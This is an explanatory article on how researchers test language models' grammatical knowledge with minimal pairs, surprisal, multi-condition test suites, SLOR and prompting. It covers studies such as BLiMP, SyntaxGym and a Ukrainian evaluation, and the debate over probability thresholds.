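# Testing grammatical knowledge in language models with minimal pairs and multi-sentence criteria

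## What a minimal-pair test measures

A syntactic test suite is a set of sentences for testing whether a language model's probabilities follow the grammar of a language. Computational linguists began building such suites for neural networks in the mid-2010s, mostly in English, and took many of their designs from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. The simplest suites compare two sentences at a time, one well formed and one that breaks a single rule. The model passes if it gives the well-formed sentence the higher probability. It doesn't have to answer a question, because the test uses probabilities that a language model computes anyway.

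### From words to sentences

A language model is a machine learning system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A good model assigns a fair amount of probability to "blue" or "clear" and very little to "refrigerator". The probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary add up to 1, so raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others.

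The oldest way to get such probabilities is to count. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a small corpus of questions to a restaurant guide, in which "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times. A bigram model, which looks back one word, therefore gives "want" a probability of 827/2,533, or about 0.33, after "I". It is the simplest useful kind of n-gram model, a model that looks back a fixed number of words. A neural language model instead computes a score for every item in its vocabulary from the words that came before, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the words that actually come next in a large body of text, without telling it which sentences are grammatical.

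The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication (the chain rule):

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar reads "given". Each word contributes its probability given everything to its left.

These products shrink very fast, and for that reason people work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

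S(wₖ) = −log₂ P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds one more. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding surprisals. Here is the sentence "The keys are lost" with invented probabilities:

| Word | Words before it | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
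| The | (start of sentence) | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| keys | The | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| are | The keys | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| lost | The keys are | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/65,536. Equivalently, the four surprisals add up to 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

Perplexity, the standard measure of how good a language model is, comes from the same numbers. It is the inverse of the text's probability, corrected for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of words:

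PPL = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

In the example, perplexity is the fourth root of 65,536, or 16. Averaging the surprisals (16 bits over 4 words is 4 bits) and raising 2 to that power gives the same result. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words at each step. Lower perplexity is better. In practice, researchers compute it over a long text held out from training. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for a bigram model and 109 for a model that uses the previous two words.

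Most current models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The surprisal of a word that spans several tokens is the sum of the surprisals of those tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, but comparing two sentences within one model avoids that problem.

### One pair of sentences

The standard example comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*:

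- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- \*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

Linguists use an asterisk to mark a sentence that breaks a rule of the grammar. A minimal pair is two sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical respect. The pair here differs in number agreement. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, and the head of this subject is the plural noun "keys".

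The shorter pair "The keys are lost" and "\*The keys is lost" is a weaker test because the noun and verb are adjacent, so a bigram model would get it right if "keys are" was frequent enough in its training data. In the longer sentence, a singular noun, "cabinet", sits between the subject and the verb. This noun makes the pair useful as a test, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is", while a model with the right rule would choose "are". Linzen and colleagues call an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's an attractor. The more general term is distractor, which covers anything placed in a sentence to lead the model to the wrong choice.

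To pass a minimal-pair test, a model only has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner. It doesn't have to give the ungrammatical sentence zero probability, and it can't, because the softmax gives every word some probability. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a surprisal of 2 bits and "is" a surprisal of 6 bits. The difference of 4 bits means that "are" is 2⁴, or 16, times as probable, so the model passes. It would also pass with a difference of a tenth of a bit. A model's pair accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would give about 50%.

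### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

A sentence is grammatical if the grammar of the language allows it. Its acceptability is how good it sounds to people who speak the language. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they infer it largely from acceptability. The two usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse, but some grammatical sentences sound bad and some ungrammatical ones sound fine.

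Some sentences sound bad even though they are grammatical, such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Here "kicked in the chaos" is short for "who was kicked in the chaos", but most readers take "kicked" for the main verb and stumble at "found". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) uses an asterisk only for sentences that break a grammatical rule, and an exclamation mark for those, like this one, that are severely difficult to process. Acceptability judgments also vary with how plausible the situation described is, not only with the sentence's form (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*).

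People also accept some ungrammatical sentences. Speakers say things like "the keys to the cabinet is", and they make the same error when judging sentences without time pressure. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, showed online participants both members of a minimal pair and asked which was more acceptable. Participants picked the grammatical sentence 96% of the time with simple subjects, as in "The author laughs", but 85% of the time when a phrase with a second noun separated the subject from the verb, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles". Some of those errors must come from inattention, but inattention is unlikely to explain the drop because it affects the easy pairs too.

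Probability is distinct from both grammaticality and acceptability. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical but very improbable when he coined it in 1957. A minimal-pair test involves all three notions. The grammar determines each sentence's label, speakers' judgments are the usual check on that label, and the model assigns each sentence a probability. Researchers hope that two sentences with nearly the same words and meaning will differ in probability mostly because one is grammatical and the other is not.

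### Two ways to score a pair

Whole-sentence scoring adds up the surprisals of all the words in each sentence and checks which total is lower. Region scoring compares surprisal only at the critical region, the word or words where the grammatical difference should show. In the cabinet pair, that is the verb, "are" or "is". The words before the verb are identical in both sentences, so their surprisals cancel out. The only difference between the methods is that whole-sentence scoring also counts the words after the verb, "on the table".

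The words after the critical region can change the result. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect with the pair "The cats are numerous" and "\*The cats is numerous". To use invented numbers, suppose that after "The cats" a model assigns a surprisal of 3 bits to "is" and 4 bits to "are", so it prefers the wrong verb. Suppose also that "numerous" has a surprisal of 10 bits after "are" and 14 bits after "is", because "are numerous" is a common phrase and "is numerous" a rare one. The two words then total 14 bits in the grammatical sentence and 17 in the ungrammatical one. Whole-sentence scoring counts the item as a success, even though the model failed to predict the right verb from its subject.

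Warstadt and colleagues scored part of their collection by both methods, got broadly similar averages, and saw no strong argument against using whole-sentence scoring alone. But the choice did matter for particular models and constructions. Transformer-XL, one of the neural networks they tested, did much worse on subject-verb agreement under whole-sentence scoring, apparently because the irrelevant end of the sentence often reversed a correct preference at the verb.

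Comparing two candidate words after the same opening is not always possible. It needs an error that shows up at one place, with all the information for detecting it to the left. Marvin and Linzen give a case where this fails:

- No students have ever lived here.
- \*Most students have ever lived here.

"Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs something like a negation earlier in the sentence. The two sentences differ in their first word, "no" or "most", but the error appears only at "ever", so Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences throughout. Those probabilities also include the first words, and "most students" is presumably a more frequent phrase than "no students". Their n-gram model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in only 6% of these pairs, and their main neural model did so in 40%, which is still below chance. A plot of the neural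 model's word-by-word probabilities suggested that it gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but not by enough to offset the higher probability of the ungrammatical sentence's opening.

Region scoring can deal with this if the critical word stays the same and the words before it change. The test is then whether the model gives "ever" a higher probability after "No students have" than after "Most students have". How common each opening is does not affect the comparison, because each probability is conditional on its own opening. A region comparison can therefore use either different words after the same context or the same word after different contexts, and a test suite has to state which it uses.

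### From one verb to large collections

Linzen and colleagues took their test sentences from Wikipedia. They tested LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of neural network that reads text word by word and keeps a running memory. They trained most of these networks explicitly on some form of the agreement task. The one trained directly to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural erred in only 0.83% of cases. They also tested an LSTM trained as an ordinary language model by comparing the probabilities it gave the two forms of the verb, and it erred in 6.78% of cases.

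Even that result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the sentences were easy. A network trained on the task using only each sentence's common nouns, in order, had an error rate of just 4.2%. On the hardest sentences, those with several distractors, the language model did worse than chance. A much larger Google model, with about a billion parameters and state of the art at the time, did only slightly better than the small model on sentences with a single distractor, choosing the wrong verb in 28.5% of them compared with 32.6%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach a network agreement, and that it needed more direct supervision.

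Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) soon overturned this conclusion using the same test. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, they showed that LSTM language models do learn agreement across distractors if they have enough capacity.

Marvin and Linzen made the method more general. Their complaint was about perplexity, which in their words "conflates multiple sources of success (or failure)" in predicting the next word. A model may predict a word well because it belongs to a stock phrase, because it fits the topic, or because the syntax calls for it, and perplexity averages over all of these. Most sentences are grammatically simple and most words are predictable from their neighbours, so a model can earn a good perplexity with little syntax. Later work did find models whose perplexity and syntactic scores diverge. As a supplement,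 Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items. Some of their agreement results, as pair accuracy:

| Construction | Example | N-gram model | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs/\*laugh | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/\*smile | 50% | 57% | 85% |
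| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/\*swim | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/\*loves swims | 50% | 84% | 78% |

The LSTM was nearly as accurate as people on the simple sentences, fell to chance when a clause separated the subject from its verb, and was more accurate than people on the verb inside the clause, which is right next to its subject. A single average would have hidden most of these differences.

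Two much broader English collections were published in 2020. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, generated from templates and grouped into 12 areas of grammar. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is small by later standards, scored 81.5% on it, compared with 61.2% for an n-gram model and an estimated 88.6% for an individual human judge. Hu and colleagues published the other collection, which has 34 test suites, 33 of them adapted from earlier studies. A test suite is a set of items that share one design and one rule for passing. An item is a set of matched sentences built from the same words, and each version is called a condition. The main difference between the collections is that BLiMP compares two whole sentences, while the suites mostly compare four sentences at a critical region and require several inequalities to all hold.

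The same group put most of this material online. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that opened with 33 suites and eight neural models. Linguists could submit new suites without training a model, and engineers could test new models on the existing suites.

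## Why comparing two sentences can reveal grammatical knowledge

The oldest objection to judging grammaticality by probability is that a sentence can be improbable but well formed. English speakers recognise Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", as a sentence, but not its reversal, "\*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky expected that ranking strings of words by their statistical resemblance to English would leave "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

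The example itself doesn't hold up. Jon Sprouse and colleagues point out that a model based on three-word sequences makes the reversed string about 38 times less probable than the original, so even a crude model ranks the two correctly. But the prediction about the whole list was right, and it still holds for models far better than any that existed in 1957. We therefore need to explain why probability is good for choosing between two versions of one sentence but bad for separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general.

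### Message and error

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation of both facts in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. They treat each sentence in a body of text as the result of two steps. Someone has a message to express, and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

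The sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the message is expressed grammatically and 0 if it isn't. P(m) is the probability that someone would want to express the message.

To keep the mathematics simple, the framework assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. It therefore treats "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages, although they describe the same event. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free wording of some message. An ungrammatical string can only result from an error, and the message most likely to have produced it is usually that of a similar grammatical string.

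The error model assumes that errors are rare and that they mostly produce something close to the intended sentence. Call the probability of an error ε, and let K be the number of different errors a person could make at that point. Any particular error then has a probability of about ε/K, and each further error multiplies the probability by ε/K again. The derivation also needs error rates to vary much less from message to message than the messages' own probabilities do. For two sentences that share a message and differ by one error, it gives roughly

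log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

For example, if ε is 1/32 and K is 4, then ε/K is 1/128, and an error adds 7 bits of surprisal.

| Sentence | Message | Error | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are lost | 16 bits | 0 bits | 16 bits |
| \*The keys is lost | 16 bits | 7 bits | 23 bits |
| The cellos are lost | 26 bits | 0 bits | 26 bits |
| \*The cellos is lost | 26 bits | 7 bits | 33 bits |

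The sentences in each pair convey the same message and differ only in the error, so the grammatical one is more probable in both pairs. Comparing sentences from different pairs gives the wrong result, because "\*The keys is lost" is eight times as probable as "The cellos are lost". People lose keys more often than cellos.

Hu and colleagues show the same thing in a real model. They take the eight strings made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gave these three a lower surprisal on average than the other five, but it also tended to assign higher probability to strings with "moon" than to strings with "moons", which may be because people talk about one moon more often than about several. It gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical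 "\*The moon emerge".

Those two strings differ by a single word, but they are not a minimal pair if the framework's definition is applied strictly. The definition requires the ungrammatical string to be, with high probability, a failed attempt at its partner's message, and "\*The moon emerge" is more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges", which is also one word away. Hu and colleagues still count the pair among the seven minimal pairs in their example. Agreement errors are often ambiguous in this way because either the noun or the verb could be the slip, so a test that used only plural subjects could be misleading.

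A badly matched pair can also make a model look worse than it is. "\*He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia". A model that ranked them this way might still have learned the rule for reflexive pronouns.

### Testing the framework

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters. For Chinese they used a small GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

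They first predicted that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. If probability reflected only grammaticality, all ungrammatical strings would be about equally improbable, and the probabilities would not correlate. They found a strong correlation in both languages, including in SCaMP, an English collection in which half the sentences are deliberately implausible. They also expected the correlation to weaken as the two sentences differed more in meaning, and it generally did. They measured this difference by converting each sentence into a vector and taking the distance between the vectors. This test used nearly all of the 280,000 pairs, but it is the least demanding of the three, because two sentences that share most of their words would have correlated probabilities under almost any theory, and even under a model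 that only counted words.

The prediction about human judgments assumes that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains. Plausibility cancels within a pair, as it does for probability, so the difference in acceptability should track the difference in log probability. To test this, Hu and colleagues needed ratings of individual sentences, which are much scarcer. They had 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, all rated on a seven-point scale. The sentences in some published pairs had little in common. One pair matched a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". To exclude such cases, they dropped the quarter of pairs whose two sentences differed most in form.

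The gaps correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened as the sentences in a pair differed more in meaning, which the framework predicts, but in Chinese it showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of distances, that the software measuring those distances may be worse for Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' judgments may reflect somewhat different things. The small sample could also explain the result. They sorted the pairs into ten bins by distance, and 213 pairs make only about 20 per bin even before the filtering, which is very few for estimating a correlation. The Chinese result leaves the framework's prediction unconfirmed more than it refutes it.

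Hu and colleagues' last prediction was that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not paired. They tested this only in English, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The models chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs, but their AUC never exceeded 0.75, whichever way the researchers computed the score. Because the prediction was only that separation might be poor, a better result would not have counted against the framework.

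The contrast is sharper within a single construction. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for six newer models on BLiMP. On the pairs that test whether words like "himself" agree with the noun they refer to, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 98% or 99% of the time. When the same sentences were not paired, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69.

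### Correcting for length and word frequency

No cut-off on raw probability could ever work for a whole language. There is no longest grammatical sentence, and a model gives some probability to every ungrammatical string. For any such string, there must then be infinitely many grammatical sentences that are less probable. A natural remedy is to remove the influence of length and of rare words before comparing sentences. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012:

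SLOR(s) = (1/N) × [log P(s) − Σ log p(wₙ)]

Here p(wₙ) is the overall frequency of the nth word, and N is the number of words. SLOR measures how much more probable each word is, on average, in this sentence than in a random jumble of words.

In the earlier example, "The keys are lost" had a surprisal of 16 bits. If its four words, drawn at random by frequency, had a total surprisal of 36 bits, its SLOR would be (36 − 16)/4, or 5 bits per word. "The cellos are lost" has a surprisal of 26 bits, but because "cellos" is rare, the total for its randomly drawn words might be 46 bits, which also gives a SLOR of 5. SLOR therefore removes the 10-bit difference between the sentences, which came from word frequency rather than grammar.

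In the framework's terms, SLOR removes only part of the variation between messages, because they differ in plausibility as well as in length and vocabulary. Hu and colleagues found that SLOR and a simple average over sentence length separated the sentences better than the other scores they tried, but neither exceeded an AUC of 0.75. SLOR also applies the same correction to every model. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) found that it overcorrects for length and frequency when the aim is to match human judgments, and that larger models need less correction for frequency.

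### Should a model need the comparison?

Some critics regard the overlap between unpaired sentences as evidence against the models. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether individual sentences were correct, and got answers close to chance. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, scored the sentences as minimal pairs and came to the opposite conclusion. According to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models were at or near ceiling on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, in which clauses nest inside one another ("The rat the cat the dog chased bit died"), and people are near chance on that too.

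In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this held people and models to different standards. The people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to favour the better of two. Someone who knows English doesn't need to hear the correct version to notice that "The keys is lost" is wrong. They argued that if probability reflects grammatical knowledge, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found for the disputed sentences classified 60% of them correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for another. For 13 other models, tested on these sentences and on BLiMP, the best thresholds classified between 55% and 61% correctly.

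Under the message-and-error framework, the absence of a threshold can't show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. In the table of keys and cellos, the imaginary model is perfectly consistent about grammar, since every error adds exactly 7 bits, yet no threshold separates the grammatical sentences (16 and 26 bits) from the ungrammatical ones (23 and 33 bits). Hu and colleagues add that a fair test has to suit what it is testing, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Language models are trained to predict text, and how predictable a text is depends in large part on how plausible its message is.

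This answers the threshold argument, I think decisively, but the critics have another one.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue that success on minimal pairs proves little, because the researcher has already ruled out every other reason for a drop in probability. In their analogy, a grimace doesn't show that a dish has too much salt, even if grimaces and salt go together perfectly in an experiment that varies only the salt.

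They tested this with 50 base sentences, each in several versions. For example, "John was craving a glass of cold water" became ungrammatical ("water cold"), pragmatically odd ("cold tears") or semantically odd ("cold laptops"). In all eight models, all three changes raised surprisal more than switching to an ordinary but less frequent phrase ("cold beer") did. But the semantically odd sentences raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models. The pragmatically odd sentences raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

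The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. "Cold laptops" changes the message to one that hardly anyone would express, so the framework also predicts a large rise in surprisal. Both sides can agree that a drop in probability doesn't by itself reveal its cause, but they disagree about whether a careful design can identify that cause, as controlled experiments do elsewhere in science. If it can, the people who write the pairs are responsible for controlling plausibility, because any difference they overlook can be mistaken for a difference in grammaticality.

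Wang and colleagues looked for a threshold inside the network instead. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies spoiled by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On unpaired BLiMP sentences, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for probability averaged over length. The classifier did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as one would want from a detector of grammar.

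Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether such a classifier merely tracks probability. They trained one on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that higher probability went with ungrammaticality. Across 25 models, average accuracy never fell by more than about 3 percentage points. With a fixed threshold, though, their classifier generally did worse than simply comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. These results weaken the claim that models don't represent grammaticality separately from likelihood. They don't show that a model uses this information when it predicts words, because the classifier learned from labels the researchers supplied.

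### Asking the model outright

Instead of comparing the probabilities of two sentences, researchers can ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in English. In one experiment, they asked whether each sentence was "a good sentence of English" and checked whether the model gave "Yes" or "No" the higher probability. They concluded that such questions can underestimate a model's grammatical knowledge, because answering also requires understanding the question. A model that had learned the relevant sentence structure but never encountered the word "grammatical" could fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

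A recent study of Ukrainian shows that prompting can go badly wrong. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs by both methods. For the prompted score, they labelled the two sentences A and B, asked the model which followed the norms of standard Ukrainian, and compared the probabilities of the two letters. They asked about every pair twice, swapping the order the second time.

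Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs. Picking letters at random would give about 50%, so these models almost always gave the same letter, whichever sentence it labeled. Instruction training mattered more than size. No model without it was consistent in 20% of pairs, even at 12 billion parameters.

Babarytskyi and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the prompted scores of such models measure a preference for a position. Their score averages the two orders, which cancels out a constant preference for one letter. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 without instruction training scored 85% this way, although it was consistent on only 19% of pairs, so the content of the sentences must have had some influence. The practical danger is asking only once. This model was right on every pair it answered consistently and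 right in only one order on the rest, so a single question in a random order would have given about 60%.

Only four models passed the 60% consistency threshold the researchers had set in advance. In three of them, prompting and probability gave statistically indistinguishable results, and in the fourth, probability did slightly better. Prompting doesn't always underestimate grammatical knowledge. One model adapted to Ukrainian, whose consistency of 57% was just below the threshold, scored 99% when prompted and 89% by probability.

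The averages over all 19 models show where probability itself can mislead:

| Ukrainian construction | Probability | Probability per token | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 95.1% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| Adjective agreement | 86.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| Numeral and noun | 84.5% | 83.9% | 75.6% |
| Case required by the verb | 76.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 77.3% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
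| Vocative | 15.3% | 32.3% | 32.5% |

Ukrainian names take the vocative form when a speaker addresses someone directly. Standard Ukrainian requires "Olezhe, come in", but the models usually gave a higher probability to the plain form, "Oleh, come in". The vocative forms have more tokens on average. Dividing by the number of tokens improves the vocative score somewhat but lowers the score on every other construction.

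A likely explanation is that the plain form is common in the text the models learned from. The message-and-error framework assumes that errors are rare. Where a form considered wrong in reference books is more common than the prescribed one, a model that has learned usage accurately will fail the pair. The low score then shows a mismatch between usage and the official standard, which is useful to anyone deploying the model, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to learn a pattern in its data.

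Probability scoring also can't be used with many models, because the researcher needs the probability of every token in a sentence they chose, not just of the words the model generates. Models with published weights allow this. Closed models do not if their providers return only text, as is the case for many of the most widely used models. Researchers can only prompt those models and count their written answers, because even the prompted score in the Ukrainian study relied on the probabilities of the letters. Babarytskyi and colleagues therefore tested only open-weight models, and they leave open whether large closed models also get the vocative wrong.

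## Choosing the grammar from a textbook and writing the test items

Nobody has a complete list of the rules of English, so nobody can check directly how much of the grammar a collection of test suites covers. An introductory syntax textbook is a convenient substitute because it has to present the main facts that linguists expect a grammar to explain. Its author chose those facts for students, without language models in mind.

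### An audit against a textbook

Hu and colleagues measured the coverage of their 34 test suites against the 2012 edition of Andrew Carnie's *Syntax*, a standard introductory textbook. Each chapter lists the ideas, rules and constraints it introduces. The researchers went through these lists for the first 15 chapters and left out the last two, which present alternative theories of syntax.

Hu and colleagues kept only the entries that are neutral between theories and refer to something observable. They excluded affix lowering, for example, which is a proposed operation that moves a tense ending such as "-ed" from its own position in the sentence structure down onto the verb. Linguists who reject the operation still agree that "She walked home" is a sentence of English, so no set of good and bad sentences tests the operation by itself. Hu and colleagues excluded the theta criterion for the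 same reason. It requires a verb's roles (who acts, who is acted on) to match its noun phrases one to one, which is one theory's explanation of why "\*The guests devoured" sounds incomplete. They kept passive sentences because every theory has to describe them. However, the list still includes some theoretical terms, such as "government" and "V → T movement", which name analyses as much as facts.

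This left 47 phenomena. The suites tested 16 of them (34%) and at least one phenomenon in 11 of the 15 chapters (73%). The chapter figure is higher because a single phenomenon is enough to count a whole chapter.

Even 16 overstates the coverage, because a phenomenon got a tick if a model needs some grasp of it to pass at least one suite, whether or not any suite was designed to test it. "Parts of speech" got a tick because of the pseudo-cleft suites, in which "What the worker did was board the plane" is fine and "\*What the worker repaired was board the plane" is not. A model has to tell verbs from nouns to pass these suites, but its knowledge of parts of speech could still be patchy elsewhere. The phenomena that no suite covers include ellipsis ("Ann left and Bill did too"), raising ("Bill seems to like Ann"), control ("Bill tried to leave") and the use of "one" to replace part of a noun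 phrase ("this box of books and that one").

Hu and colleagues first assembled their test suites, mostly from earlier studies, and then compared them with Carnie's textbook. The selection therefore reflects what psycholinguists and computational linguists had already found interesting. Ten of the suites test garden-path sentences or negative polarity items, neither of which appears by name among the 47 phenomena from the book. Someone using a textbook as a plan would instead list the phenomena first, then check whether each can be tested with two matched sentences of which only one is acceptable.

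### Six groups of suites

Hu and colleagues sorted their suites into six groups, which they call circuits, by the kind of processing a model needs to pass them. In this table, question marks indicate a doubtful sentence, and the exclamation mark, as before, indicates a sentence that is hard to process.

| Group | Suites | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | The farmer near the clerks knows many people | \*The farmer ... know many people |
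| Licensing | 10 | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck | \*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck |
| Garden-path effects | 6 | As the ship crossed, the waters remained blue and calm | !As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm |
| Gross syntactic expectation | 4 | After the minister praised the building, it started to rain | \*After the minister praised the building |
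| Centre embedding | 2 | The painting that the artist painted deteriorated | ??The painting that the artist deteriorated painted |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know what our uncle grabbed at the party | \*I know what our uncle grabbed the food at the party |

(The numbers that Hu and colleagues give for the groups add up to 33, one short of their total.)

Licensing covers words that need another word in the right structural position. "Any" needs a negation such as "no". The "no" in "that respected no guard" doesn't license it, although it is closer to "any", because it is inside a clause that only describes the managers. In the long-distance example, "what" is already the object of "grabbed", so "the food" can't be its object too.

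The centre-embedding example is less purely grammatical than the others. Its two versions have the same words, and the worse one is bad partly because paintings don't paint and artists don't usually deteriorate. Hu and colleagues deliberately relied on how plausible each subject is with its verb, and on whether the verb takes an object, to test whether a model tracks which verb belongs to which noun.

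The list of suites also determines how much each area of grammar counts toward the average score. Licensing has ten suites and agreement has three, so failing at licensing lowers the average far more than failing at agreement, though nothing in English grammar justifies that ratio.

The list has to change for another language. In *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*, Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) adapted 11 of the English suites to Spanish and wrote 15 new ones. The agreement group grew the most. A Spanish adjective has to match its noun in gender and number, as in "discos usados" (used records), and English has no comparable rule. They dropped the garden path in "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" because the ambiguity doesn't exist in Spanish. They also added a seventh group on word order, since Spanish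 allows both "Ana compró un libro" and "Compró un libro Ana" (Ana bought a book) but requires the verb before the subject in the question "¿Qué compró Ana?" (What did Ana buy?).

### What fits into a template

Warstadt and colleagues used textbooks more loosely when they built BLiMP. They surveyed several, treated frequent appearance in them as an informal sign that linguists consider a phenomenon central, and reported that nearly all of BLiMP's contents appear in at least one. They gave no percentage. They call each of the 67 sets of pairs a paradigm. Seven of the 12 areas of grammar have no suite of their own in the collection of Hu and colleagues:

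| Area | Paradigms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing/\*boasting Mark |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair/\*chairs |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing?/\*Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound/\*unable to be a fish escaping |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than/\*at most six guys |
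| Ellipsis | 2 | Stacey cleans a few/\*a few important |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke/\*broken the unicycle |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. In the example, "which" can't go to the front and leave "bikes" behind.

Where possible, Warstadt and colleagues tested the same grammatical fact in two ways. One paradigm changes the noun ("that chair/\*chairs"), and another changes the determiner ("that/\*those chair"). A model that simply favoured singular nouns would do well on some of these pairs and badly on others.

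BLiMP included a phenomenon only if a template could describe it and the two sentences in a pair could have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. These requirements excluded a lot. Ellipsis shortens sentences, so BLiMP includes only a special case in which both versions have the same number of words. Irregular verbs appear only in forms that exist, such as "broken", because "\*breaked" was missing from some models' vocabularies.

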